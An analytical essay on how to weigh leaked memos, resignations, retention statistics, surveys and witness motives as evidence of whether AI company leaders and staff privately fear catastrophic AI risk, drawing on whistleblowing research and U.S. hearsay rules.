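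| Private text | Compared with public statements | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei on Gulf money, 2025 | More willing to deal with autocrats | Money |
| Amodei on the Pentagon deal, 2026 | About the same on misuse; much harsher on people | Rivals and politics |
| Altman's staff memo, 2026 | The same | Military use and reputation |
| Amodei's notes at OpenAI | More alarmed than OpenAI's charter | Altman's honesty, and a race to AGI |
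| Murati's reply to Leike | Less committed than OpenAI's promise | Computing power |

In 2015 Altman blogged that a superhuman machine might wipe people out while pursuing some other goal. In June 2025 he wrote, "We'll all get better stuff." In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz said that Altman was either lying then or lying now. The interviewer, David Remnick, suggested that research might have reassured him, and Marantz replied that Altman hadn't offered that explanation. But people do change their minds without explaining why. A private message in which Altman dismissed the danger while he was warning about it would be much better evidence of insincerity than two blog posts ten years apart, and Marantz and Farrow described no such message.

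### Who the author expected to read it

A message to a whole company is partly public, because any reader could leak it. Suppose, for illustration, that each reader independently has a 1 in 2,000 chance of passing a message to a reporter. The table ranks four kinds of private writing by how much the writer shapes them for readers, from least to most.

| Kind of writing | Readers | Chance of a leak | What the writer has reason to adjust for |
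|---|---|---|---|
| Diary | 0 | None | Wanting to think well of oneself |
| Message to a co-founder | 1 | 0.05% | Whatever the writer wants from that person |
| Message to a small team | 10 | 0.5% | Morale and authority |
| Company-wide memo | 2,000 | 63% | Staff loyalty and the likely news story |

The order of the rows isn't fixed, since a plea to a rich co-founder may be more calculated than a note to a team. Amodei's notes belong between the first two rows because he wasn't writing to please anyone, but may have expected to use a record of his disputes with Altman one day. Brockman's journal is closer to a diary.

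By 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, could hardly have expected a company-wide memo to stay private. Semafor observed that every word from him had become a potential news story. He also had outsiders in mind. He wrote that his main concern was "how to make sure it doesn't work on OpenAI employees", where "it" meant Altman's version of events. Yet he called those employees "sort of a gullible bunch", which was unlikely to win them over. He probably hoped that his arguments would reach them but didn't expect them to read his exact words.

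Loyalty matters even more at a company whose staff joined because of its principles. A person briefed on the dispute told Reuters that Amodei could not appear to give in "without alienating a core group of employees". Alarmed messages to those employees, and the private fears that Coxon reported, could therefore be partly an effort to keep staff. The parts of a staff memo that its readers will dislike deserve more trust, so Amodei's admission about dictators is more credible than his assurance in the Pentagon memo that the public saw Anthropic as "the heroes".

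Altman's private statements are harder to interpret. According to thezvi, he warned US intelligence officials in the summer of 2017 about a Chinese "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions in public money to match it. Asked for evidence, he said, "I've heard things." He says he doesn't recall putting it in exactly that way. He raised this alarm in private, but he was asking for money. Farrow's impression is that Altman "very often wants what you want in this moment" and believes what he says while he is saying it. If so, even his one-to-one messages are better evidence of what his listeners wanted than of what he believes, and he may have no settled private belief for a leak to reveal.

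### What leakers and reporters choose

Leakers choose material that is embarrassing or dramatic, unlike litigants, who choose what helps their case. The person who leaked the Pentagon memo probably wasn't acting for Anthropic. Semafor reported that the White House had been working on a way to calm the dispute, and Peers, in *Anthropic CEO’s Candid Comments Imperil Chances of a Compromise*, thought the memo put a settlement at risk. These reports are consistent with Amodei's statement that the company neither leaked the memo nor asked anyone to.

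Whoever gave *The New Yorker* its documents may have had different motives from the people who wrote them. Amodei wrote his notes before Anthropic existed, so he wasn't trying to damage a competitor, but someone who passed them to reporters years later could have been.

Of these documents, only the Pentagon memo is available in full, so readers could find its technical argument among the insults. They have only extracts from the others, though the people described can sometimes respond. Notes from the time record that Holden Karnofsky, then a director, voted against OpenAI's for-profit structure, but OpenAI produced minutes recording that he abstained.

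A well-chosen quotation can also mislead. When the reporters asked to meet researchers working on "existential safety", an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon answered that the alignment team was one of the company's largest research programmes and among those with the most computing power. The representative may not have known the phrase.

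Leakers favour embarrassing material, so it is some evidence of sincerity that no message has appeared in which Amodei or Altman told colleagues that the talk of catastrophe was only marketing. Newspapers would want such a message far more than anything in these papers. Suppose there was a 30% chance that one would have come out by now if a company was overstating the danger, and a 1% chance, through some misunderstood joke, if it was sincere. Its absence then favours sincerity by about 1.4 to one. But an executive who was faking concern would know better than to admit it in writing to 2,000 people. If the 30% is really 5%, the ratio falls to 1.04, and the absence is almost no evidence at all.

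## Who leaves, who speaks and who stays silent

Employees choose whether to resign and whether to say why, much as leakers choose which documents outsiders see. OpenAI has about 10,000 staff, so critics can fairly object that Leike, Kokotajlo and Campbell may be an unrepresentative few. It is just as easy to mistake silence for a lack of concern, because the thousands who have said nothing may include many who are frightened. Both problems are selection effects, distortions that arise because the people outsiders hear from aren't typical. The size of these effects depends on who joins a safety team, who leaves it and which of those who leave are heard.

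### From the safety team to the news

People who already fear AI are more likely to apply for a job making it safe, so a safety team can be full of worried people at a company where hardly anyone else is. Their fear may be sincere, but many of them had it before they saw anything confidential, so it is poor evidence of what their executives think. People's fears also influence which company they join. Anthropic probably attracts recruits who share its founders' fears, which would partly explain why its staff backed Coxon more bluntly than OpenAI's did.

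Staff who worry about AI risk have extra reasons to leave a company whose managers don't share their worry. They lose arguments over computing power and stop trusting their managers, as Leike and Kokotajlo did. If their managers do share the worry, they may feel useful and stay, like Hubinger. Companies with less worried managers can therefore lose their worried staff faster.

People who leave for better pay rarely publish an explanation, and newspapers would rarely print one, but a departing employee who writes that her colleagues expect to die gets a headline. A few such departures a year can look like an exodus, even if most of the staff are calm.

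Contracts and fear can discourage employees from speaking. OpenAI's old exit agreements put vested shares at risk, and IZA World of Labor's *Promoting internal whistleblowing in organizations* notes that employees may also keep quiet for moral reasons or from fear of retaliation. Many people at a company can therefore be frightened without any of them giving a warning.

### How much a count of warnings is worth

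Two imaginary companies illustrate how much these effects matter. At the calm company, 10% of all staff are alarmed about AI, and at the alarmed company 60% are. Each has a safety team of 90, roughly the size of the AI responsibility team that Google decided to move from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Turnover at both is 18% a year, close to OpenAI's rate in figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025).

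| Assumption | Calm company | Alarmed company | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all staff who are alarmed | 10% | 60% | Invented |
| How much likelier an alarmed person is to join the safety team | 6 times | 6 times | Invented |
| Size of the safety team | 90 | 90 | DIGITIMES, for Google |
| Yearly turnover | 18% | 18% | Derived from SignalFire, for OpenAI |
| Share of alarmed leavers who warn the public | 20% | 20% | Invented |

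If a fraction $a$ of the staff are alarmed, and alarmed people are $k$ times as likely as others to join the safety team, the alarmed share of the team is

$$\frac{ka}{ka+(1-a)}$$

With $k$ at 6, that is 40% of the team at the calm company and 90% at the alarmed one. The alarmed company's safety team therefore has only 2.25 times as many alarmed people as the calm company's, whereas the ratio would be six among 90 employees picked at random from each company.

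| | Calm company | Alarmed company | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed members of the safety team | 36 | 81 | 2.25 |
| Alarmed members who leave in a year | 6.5 | 14.6 | 2.25 |
| Public warnings expected in a year | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.25 |
| The same, if alarmed staff leave the calm company at twice the ordinary rate | 2.6 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| The same, if contracts also cut the share who speak at the alarmed company to 5% | 2.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

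In the last row the calm company produces more than three times as many warnings as the alarmed one.

The likelihood ratio also depends on how many warnings appear. If people decide independently, and the expected numbers are $\lambda_A$ at the alarmed company and $\lambda_C$ at the calm one, then $n$ warnings favour the alarmed company by

$$\left(\frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_C}\right)^{n}e^{\lambda_C-\lambda_A}$$

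| Warnings in the year | Same turnover and freedom to speak | Alarmed staff leave the calm company faster | Contracts also silence the alarmed company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.7 | 6.4 |
| Two | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Five | 11 | 1.3 | 0.01 |

In the simplest version, two public warnings from one team in a year don't change the odds that the company's staff are generally alarmed, though they would probably be big news. Five warnings are strong evidence of general alarm in that version. They are almost no evidence if frustration drives worried people out of calm companies, and they are strong evidence of a calm staff if only alarmed companies silence people. The final column is an extreme case. A reader who knew that both companies used contracts that silence people would apply the 5% to both, and the ratio of expected warnings would return to 1.1.

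The example is about how common alarm is. Selection bias weakens testimony about particular events much less. For instance, Murati swore that Altman misreported legal advice to her, and whether he did doesn't depend on whether she was a typical employee.

### How quickly people leave AI companies

SignalFire calculated how many employees stayed at AI companies for two years, counting only those hired at least two years earlier. If people leave at a steady rate and a fraction $r$ remain after two years, the share leaving each year is $1-\sqrt{r}$.

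| Company | Still there after two years | Implied yearly loss | Expected leavers from a team of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | 11 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 16 |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 18 |

SignalFire (2026) estimates that about 9% of engineers at twelve large technology companies leave each year. At that rate, a safety team of this size would lose eight or more people in an ordinary year even if nobody on it had a complaint. At OpenAI's rate of 18%, about 36 of its roughly 200 safety staff would leave each year.

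These rates are only rough substitutes for what the example needs, because they cover all employees and come from self-written LinkedIn profiles. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the Anthropic figure covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023, when the company was tiny. Small headcounts and short histories make retention at Anthropic and OpenAI hard to judge, according to Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025).

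The figures are still good enough to show that OpenAI's staff losses in 2024 were abnormal. Nearly half its AGI safety staff left, and if they did so within twelve months, the rate was more than twice the company's usual one. A team of 30 with 18% annual turnover would have about a 3 in 10,000 chance of losing 14 or more members in a year, if each person decided independently whether to leave.

They didn't decide independently. Friends leave together, Sutskever had lost his influence, and OpenAI closed the superalignment team. Any of these could lead people to leave without making them more afraid of AI. But something about working on safety at OpenAI was driving people away, which makes the middle column of the likelihood table the most realistic for that year. In that column, the number of warnings barely helps us tell a company that is alarmed throughout from one with a frustrated minority.

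### DeepMind's departures and the moves to Anthropic

Even more prominent people left Google DeepMind in June 2026. Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on its Gemini models, went to OpenAI. Within a day, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-predicting system AlphaFold, went to Anthropic, and his AlphaFold colleagues Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel soon followed.

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites five current and former employees, who explained the recent exits by mentioning cash offers from rivals, frustration over Google's place in the AI race, sinking morale, and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. A former engineer added that people who had joined a research lab suddenly had to build products. Fear of AI was not among the reasons they gave, though they were a small sample and chose to talk to a reporter. If the people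 who left had been safety researchers, many readers would have assumed that something had scared them.

Nolan also reports figures from Zeki Data, which uses public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies. In the third quarter of 2026 DeepMind hired about two researchers and engineers for each one who left, down from twelve in the second quarter of 2023. In 2025 the ratio of hires to departures was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic.

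Anthropic's ratio of 22 hires per departure depends on how fast it hires as well as how many staff it keeps, so it isn't a direct measure of loyalty. Two companies that each lose 10% of their staff would have ratios of 2 and 20 if the first hired 20% of its headcount and the second 200%. Zeki puts yearly growth in research and engineering staff at 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. If those rates held in 2025, Anthropic lost about 7% of its starting headcount that year and OpenAI about 21%, a threefold difference, compared with a fourfold difference in their hiring ratios.

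Moves between developers are ambiguous evidence of belief, because someone who fears AI would presumably prefer the more careful employer, but engineers also move for other reasons. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost eleven to one in Anthropic's favor. SignalFire partly attributed the pattern to Anthropic being "the hot new startup".

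Zeki's ratios give a rough idea of how much of the eight-to-one imbalance needs any special explanation. Imagine that everyone who leaves a developer takes a random vacancy elsewhere. The flow from OpenAI to Anthropic is then proportional to OpenAI's leavers times Anthropic's hires, and the reverse flow to Anthropic's leavers times OpenAI's hires. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{22}{5.7}\approx 3.9$$

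About half of the imbalance would arise even if leavers had no preference between the two companies. This estimate mixes two data sets, and people may stay at Anthropic because they think the company is careful, so I wouldn't rely on it heavily. The remaining factor of two could reflect fear of AI, but rising share prices and friends who had already moved would also explain it.

Where people went after leaving DeepMind also suggests that safety wasn't the main attraction. Over the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta has a much weaker reputation for caution than Anthropic, but it was offering a lot of money.

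Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher, resigned in protest over a Pentagon deal that he said lacked safeguards against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance (Kanchwala, 2026, *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*). About 600 Google employees had reportedly opposed the agreement, so Turner's resignation alone would greatly understate the opposition.

### Asking the people who stay silent

Surveys can reach people who would never resign or sign anything. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, the median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from losing control of AI was 10%, so at least half of those who answered put it at 10% or more. Fear on that scale therefore extends beyond people who quit AI companies, and even beyond people who work at them.

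The survey covered the wider field, so it can't show what staff at OpenAI or Anthropic think. It also has its own selection effect, since worried researchers may be more willing to answer questions about extinction. Marks and Lambert were giving personal impressions when they wrote about how common the fear is among staff.

A small random sample would be much stronger evidence than a long list of resignations. In the earlier example of two safety teams of 90, 36 members were alarmed at the calm company and 81 at the alarmed one. If an outsider picked five members at random and all five privately said they were alarmed, that would favour the alarmed company by about 68 to one. Five public resignations favoured it by only 1.3 to one when frustrated staff were leaving the calm company faster.

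OpenAI's embedded assessors could do something like this if the company let them choose whom to interview. OpenAI currently limits them to a list of approved employees, which reintroduces the selection that random choice would remove. The answers would also need to be anonymous, because a frightened employee who expects her manager to read her reply may give the same answer as a calm one.

### Directors who leave without warning

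Finance researchers have studied a similar problem with far more data. In *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*, Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015) followed outside directors at 2,282 American companies from 1999 to 2010. They used a statistical model to estimate each director's chance of leaving, based on age, attendance, other jobs and, in one version, the company's performance. They called a departure a surprise if the director's estimated chance of staying another year had been above 75%. About 30% of the 7,154 departures were surprises.

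They then checked what happened to each company over the following twelve months.

| Event | Usual yearly chance | Increase after a surprise departure |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the accounts because of irregularities | 1.6% | 0.4 points |
| Shareholder lawsuit alleging fraud | 3.8% | 0.9 points |
| Extreme fall in the share price | 13.8% | 1.3 points |
| Any of these, or a badly received takeover | 18.8% | 3.1 points |

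When the researchers counted all departures, they found no significant increase in any of these events. An increase appeared only after they excluded people who would probably have left anyway. Most commentators on AI safety teams skip this step and treat every resignation as informative.

To find out whether losing a director causes the trouble, Fahlenbrach and colleagues looked at 124 directors who had died. Accounting performance didn't get worse after those deaths, and the combined measure of bad events didn't rise significantly. That suggests the other directors had left because they saw trouble coming, although the researchers couldn't rule out that departures themselves contribute to extreme falls in the share price.

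In a smaller sample with clear announcement dates, only two of the people who left unexpectedly cited a disagreement with management. Most of the others gave no reason or a personal one, such as having too many commitments. An unexpected departure can therefore be informative even when the farewell is bland. Among AI researchers, the obvious sign to look for would be a resignation shortly before shares vest.

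But the signal is weak, because raising the chance of a bad event from 18.8% to 21.9% multiplies the odds by only about 1.2. Directors see the accounts and can question the chief executive, yet their unexpected departures shift the odds less than many readers would after one researcher's resignation letter. A letter is more informative in one way, because the writer explains what they were worried about.

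### Companies with more internal complaints

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) tested outsiders' usual assumption that a company whose staff complain a lot has a lot wrong with it. They used nearly two million reports that people, mostly employees, had sent to over 1,000 American public companies through hotlines run by one supplier. About 55% of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment, 16% business ethics and 8% workplace safety. Under 1% concerned accounting, although an accounting law required companies to have the hotlines.

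Companies that received more reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and serious lawsuits. In an earlier version of the study, which the two professors summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), a company one standard deviation above average in its use of the system had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. Their explanation is that every company has problems and reports help managers deal with them early.

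The study doesn't prove that complaints prevent lawsuits, because good management could lead to both more complaints and fewer lawsuits. The companies that used their hotlines most were also older and more profitable, and in one subsample those with weaker governance used them less. Either way, a high number of complaints at an AI company may mean that staff expect somebody to listen.

It is risky to compare developers by how much their staff say. Anthropic's employees talk about extinction more freely than OpenAI's, but some of that difference may come from how safe each group feels doing so. It is also risky to treat a lack of internal complaints as good news, because reporting channels may not work. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) cites a field study of almost 250 firms by Soltes, who hit at least one obstacle in 20% of his attempts to report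 misconduct. Some phone lines were dead, and one person who answered didn't know that the number was the whistleblowing hotline.

### Reading all the documents

To study the oil company ExxonMobil, Supran and Oreskes (2017) collected 187 documents about climate change for *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*: 32 internal papers, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 47 other publications and 36 advertorials (paid advertisements written like opinion articles) from *The New York Times*. This method is much better than quoting a company's most striking email, which people tend to do when they want to know what it privately believes.

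For each document, they recorded whether it acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by humans, doubted it, did both or took no position. They coded separately for whether it treated the effects as serious and whether it doubted that anyone could solve the problem. To avoid penalizing the company for honest uncertainty, they didn't count doubts about warming up to 1990, or about the human cause up to 1995, as unreasonable. One of them coded every document. As a check, both independently coded 36 documents chosen at random, and they agreed on a document's overall position 89% of the time.

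"Assessing ExxonMobil's Climate Change Communications (1977–2014)" found that 80% of the company's internal documents and 83% of its peer-reviewed papers acknowledged human-caused warming. Only 12% of its advertorials did, while 81% expressed doubt. In the terms used for AI developers, the advertorials were a case of understatement, and comparing the documents showed this better than any single quotation could have.

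ExxonMobil vice president Vijay Swarup objected that the study covered less than 3% of the available advertorials and blurred the difference between Exxon and Mobil, which were separate companies until they merged. Supran and Oreskes (2020) answered in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* that at most 4% of the advertorials took any position on climate change. They also coded a larger set of 1,448 advertisements and reported that this strengthened the result.

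The complaint about the merger is the more serious of the two, because if one company was candid in private and another expressed doubt in public, that wouldn't show that either was inconsistent. Supran and Oreskes replied that they had attributed every advertorial to the right company, and they produced a 1983 Mobil report that discussed possible warming of 3 to 6 degrees Fahrenheit. The report is good evidence that Mobil knew of the concern, though it also stressed the scientific uncertainty. Swarup also relied on a critical review that ExxonMobil had paid an academic, Kimberly Neuendorf, to write. The payment is a reason to read her review carefully, but it doesn't make her criticisms wrong.

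Someone could apply the same method to AI developers, using the thousands of pages from Musk's lawsuit and the founders' blogs, interviews and testimony. Two people would independently record whether each document treats catastrophe as a real possibility, how likely and how soon it says catastrophe is, and whether the writer was asking the reader for something. Comparing private and public documents by the same person from the same year would avoid the problem with Exxon and Mobil. If executives regularly acknowledged the danger in public but doubted it in private, that would be strong evidence that they overstated it.

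The hardest documents to code would be the many private ones that never mention catastrophe. A message about salaries should count as taking no position, because people who are afraid of AI also have to discuss salaries. Silence about danger is more informative in a private plan for releasing a powerful new model, because a frightened executive would have had good reason to mention it. The coders would need to decide which documents belong in this second group before reading them, or they could get almost any answer they wanted.

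## Grudges, rival employers and money

Even a representative group of witnesses could all be wrong in the same direction, and most of the people who have spoken against OpenAI had something to gain or a grudge. Sutskever and Murati now run rival companies, and Leike and Markov went to Anthropic. Toner lost her board seat in the fight she testified about. Kokotajlo leads a forecasting group that probably gets more attention and donations when people are afraid of AI, and Coxon became famous overnight. Musk, whose lawsuit produced most of the testimony, controls a competitor.

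These interests can distort the witnesses' accounts even if none of them is lying. Someone who loses a power struggle may remember the winner as more dishonest than he was, and someone known for a warning may be slow to notice evidence against it. Many of the witnesses also know one another, and several accounts with the same slant aren't much better evidence than one. Some of their most important claims are about private conversations that nobody recorded. A sceptic can fairly say that much of the case against these companies rests on the word of competitors and people who left unhappy.

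### Why someone spoke, and whether it is true

Critics often treat a motive as if it showed that a claim was false. What it mainly explains is why the person spoke.

A motive weakens evidence most when the evidence is a choice, such as a resignation. We infer fear from it because fear seems to be the best explanation, so a better explanation, such as a rival's job offer, removes most of the reason for the inference. But if a man who left for a higher salary says that his old employer skipped a safety test, his new salary has no effect on whether the employer skipped it.

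A whistleblower's motive matters if it makes them more willing to invent the story. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a manager without a grudge has a 5% chance of reporting that her boss lied if he did, and a 0.1% chance if he didn't. Her report is then 50 times as likely if he lied. A grudge might raise the two chances to 40% and 2%. The grudge now explains very well why she spoke, but her report is still 20 times as likely if he lied. If her claim is too vague to disprove, the 2% chance might rise to 20%, and the ratio would fall to 2.

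A witness may also resent a company because of the conduct they are reporting. If a company mistreats people who raise problems, its best-informed critics will have grudges, and a reader who ignores everyone with a grudge will end up believing the company.

### What American courts do with interested witnesses

American courts once refused to hear testimony from people with a stake in the case. The Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975, dropped that ban in federal courts. The drafters' note to *Rule 601* says that most American jurisdictions had already done so. Courts now generally let interested people testify and leave the jury to decide how much to believe.

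Courts are stricter about hearsay, a statement made outside the trial that one side offers as proof that the statement is true. The speaker was usually not under oath, the jury couldn't watch her and nobody could cross-examine her. Most of the evidence about AI developers is hearsay. Courts admit some of it, for reasons that are useful outside court too.

A court may hear a **statement against interest** from someone who can't or won't testify. The statement must have been so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if she believed it. The rule is based on the assumption that people don't damage themselves "unless satisfied for good reason" that what they say is true, according to the drafters' notes in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013). This gives some protection against lies but very little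 against honest mistakes.

In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the parts of a confession that hurt the speaker don't make the other parts more credible, because mixing falsehood with truth is "one of the most effective ways to lie". Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in Reginald Harris's rental car. He confessed to carrying it but said it belonged to Fredel Williamson, and added a story about a Cuban supplier that he later withdrew.

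Hubinger's reply to Coxon should be divided in the same way. His admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for superintelligence deserves extra credence because it was awkward for his employer, but it does not make his remark that Anthropic "is trying its best" more credible.

The drafters also wanted the rule to cover statements that expose the speaker to hatred, ridicule or disgrace. Congress removed that part because the House thought such statements weren't reliable enough. Much of what AI insiders admit, like Amodei's message about enriching dictators, is only embarrassing. It probably wouldn't qualify under the rule, but a reader outside court can still give it some weight.

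Musk's lawyers could use Brockman's journal against him as an opposing party's statement because he was a defendant, whether or not an entry hurt him when he wrote it. According to the notes in the U.S. Government Publishing Office edition of the Federal Rules of Evidence, this rule comes from the adversary system, in which each side presents its own case, and requires no guarantee that the statement is trustworthy. A document can therefore become a court exhibit without a judge finding it believable. Brockman couldn't have used the same rule to show the jury his more flattering entries.

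The rule also covers what employees say about their work, but only while they are employed. Somebody suing Anthropic could probably use Hubinger's post, but not what Coxon wrote after resigning. The limit excludes statements by some bitter former employees, but also by people who didn't feel free to speak until they had left.

The hearsay exception for state of mind is the rule most relevant to what developers believe. It allows a statement of what someone feels or intends at the time, but not a statement of belief offered to prove that the belief is correct. Sutskever's 2017 remark about "ex risk" could show that he was concerned about extinction, but not that AI might cause it. The drafters thought that without this limit the exception would virtually destroy the hearsay rule. They regarded the state-of-mind exception as a special case of the one for remarks people make on the spot, before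 they have had time to invent anything. But its wording doesn't require spontaneity, so it might also allow a statement of fear that someone had carefully composed for a donor, as Brockman may have done in January 2018.

Coxon's account of frightened executives includes both what they told him and what he told the public. Under Rule 805, in *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)*, each statement needs its own hearsay exception. The executives' words might qualify as evidence of their state of mind, but Coxon would probably have to testify that he heard them.

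The rules of evidence treat an action as hearsay only if the person meant it to communicate something. The drafters reasoned that someone who isn't trying to communicate has little reason to deceive. An AI researcher who quietly stopped saving for retirement would be an example. A resignation timed to match a newspaper article is meant to persuade people, so it needs the same scrutiny as a speech.

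### Bias and cross-examination

When a witness testifies, the other side can try to show that she is biased. In *United States v. Abel* (1984), the Supreme Court described bias as a relationship that might lead a witness to slant testimony, "unconsciously or otherwise", because of liking, dislike, fear or self-interest. In that case, a witness and the defendant had belonged to the same prison gang, and the jury could hear about it without proof that either man shared the gang's beliefs. By the same reasoning, Toner's links to people close to Anthropic are relevant, but they don't show that she said anything false.

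Courts also let lawyers reveal that a witness is suing the other side. *United States v. Shelly Grant Gambler, AKA Grant Gambler* gives two reasons that apply here: the witness may have money at stake, and lawsuits make people hostile to each other.

Cross-examination can also expose gaps in what a witness knows. The rules, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, require witnesses to have personal knowledge of what they describe, and OpenAI's lawyer showed how little of Sutskever's memo met that standard. But skilled questioning can push honest people into changing their answers. Valentine and Maras (2011), in *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*, showed 22 students a video of a staged theft. Four weeks later, a trainee barrister cross-examined them, trying to get them to change their evidence on four points, and 73% changed it on at least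 one. Students trying to remember a short video are probably easier to sway than executives whose lawyers have prepared them. With executives, I would worry more that a practised witness reveals nothing.

Until 1 December 2026, jurors in U.S. federal courts could treat a witness's earlier, inconsistent statement as proof of what happened only if she had made it under penalty of perjury. Otherwise they could use it only to doubt her testimony. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) removed the perjury condition, and Bloomberg Government's *Federal Rules Changes Run the Gamut. Practitioners Must Take Note* explains that all such statements can now count as evidence of what happened.

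At a future trial about OpenAI, jurors could accept an executive's old text message over her testimony. The usual argument is that she wrote the message closer to the events and before a lawsuit could influence her. But people can have motives for their earlier statements too. Murati, for example, sent her November 2023 texts while trying to hold the company together.

### People who exposed corporate fraud

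Research on fraud partly tests whether angry or paid informants are worth listening to. For *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004. They kept those against large American companies and removed cases that judges had dismissed, that had settled for less than $3 million or that otherwise looked weak. That left 216 alleged frauds, most of which were settled without an admission of guilt. The researchers searched about 800 news articles per case to find out who had first exposed the problem.

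The company's own management or board exposed the problem in 64 cases. Employees exposed 17% of the other 152, more than any other group. Auditors exposed about 10% and the SEC 7%.

Speaking out often went badly for the employees. Of the 27 in the sample, 37% hid their identity (the draft's introduction gives 45%). Among the named employees, 82% said the company had dismissed them, forced them out or significantly changed their job. These employees decided that speaking out was worth it, so the average employee would probably expect even worse.

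In 29% of the cases with a named employee, the employee also sued for wrongful dismissal. Dyck and colleagues couldn't tell whether the company had fired the employee for complaining internally or the employee had exposed the fraud in revenge for being fired. Even if some employees did want revenge, their accusations were still strong enough to pass the researchers' filters.

Rewards made a large difference to how often employees exposed fraud. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the federal government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. This matters most in industries that sell a lot to the government, such as healthcare, where employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% elsewhere. Three employees whose cases had settled received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

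If such sums attracted false accusations, there should have been more weak lawsuits in healthcare, but a smaller share of healthcare suits were frivolous, meaning that a judge dismissed them or they settled for under $3 million. This evidence is encouraging but indirect. Lawyers for shareholders bring these suits, often after a fall in the share price, so the failure rate doesn't measure how often employees are wrong.

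A bigger limitation is that the sample would normally exclude employees who made false accusations, because the researchers began with cases that looked sound. The study therefore shows that people with grudges or a financial motive exposed many serious problems, but not what fraction of such people were right.

Ted Beatty, a former trainee at the energy company Dynegy, is an extreme example of a whistleblower with a financial motive. He bet against its shares until he realised that this broke insider-trading rules, then offered what he knew to an investor, a lawyer, a newspaper and the government. He got only a small consulting contract. But his wish to be paid had no bearing on whether Dynegy had misled its investors.

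Fraud also leaves financial records that investigators can check, while a conversation about extinction may leave no record. The study is therefore more relevant to Murati's claim about a safety review than to Coxon's about private fear. Fame is also a more plausible motive in AI than in corporate fraud. Dyck and colleagues describe reputational incentives in their abstract as generally weak except for journalists, whereas a researcher who warns about AI can now become a public figure within a day.

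### The same questions for every witness

Readers can compare the witnesses, rather than trusting or dismissing them all, by asking what each lost and gained by speaking, whether the claim was specific, whether it hurt the witness's own side, and whether anyone with opposite interests confirmed it.

| Witness and claim | Cost | Possible gain | Specific? | Against own side? | Confirmed by an opponent? |
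|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever: Altman habitually lied | Board seat; perhaps some of the value of his OpenAI stake | Altman's removal; later, harm to a rival | Partly; much was second-hand | Yes; he admitted not checking | Only that the board had lost trust |
| Murati: Altman misreported legal advice | Risk of perjury if false | Harm to a rival | Yes | Partly; she had worked for his return | No, though Kwon could settle it |
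| Toner: Altman withheld information | Little by the time she spoke | Vindication | Yes | No | Only that the board had lost trust |
| Kokotajlo: OpenAI tied shares to silence | About $1.7 million at risk | Attention | Yes | No | Yes; OpenAI dropped the terms |
| Markov: the charter was "a smoke screen" | His OpenAI shares, if Musk won | Harm to his new employer's rival | No; he inferred it | Yes, financially | No |
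| Campbell: OpenAI lost interest in long-term safety | Perhaps some goodwill | Nothing obvious | Partly; she named closed teams | Yes; xAI was probably worse | Partly; OpenAI had closed superalignment openly |
| Coxon: executives are more afraid than they sound | Unvested shares | Fame and a political platform | No names or figures | Yes; he had seen no compromise on safety at Anthropic | The fear, by staff who stayed; the gap, by nobody |
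| Hubinger: over 10% risk, and no plan yet | Some awkwardness | Perhaps more resources | Yes | Yes | Coxon, who had quit in protest, agrees |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni: OpenAI punished them unfairly | Possible legal trouble | Their reputations | Yes | Yes; they described possible breaches | No |

The answers shouldn't be added up into a score, because they help judge different things. What someone lost or risked by speaking is most useful for judging whether she believes what she says, while specific details and confirmation are more useful for judging whether an event happened. OpenAI's documents and its response have put Kokotajlo's claim about the contracts beyond serious dispute, and would have done so even if he had hated the company.

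In their released testimony, Sutskever, Murati and Toner don't accuse Altman of privately dismissing the danger. If they wanted to hurt him, this omission is more informative, because the accusation would have been damaging and hard to disprove. It is mild evidence that they never heard him dismiss the danger, though the lawyers were mostly asking about other things.

### Company denials

Companies have motives too, and their spokespeople are paid to present them well. The same questions therefore apply to what they say.

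| Company statement | Cost | Possible gain | Specific? | Against own side? | Confirmed by an opponent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman: he didn't know about the threat to vested shares | Some embarrassment | Less blame | Yes | Partly; he said he should have known | No; his signature on related papers counts against it |
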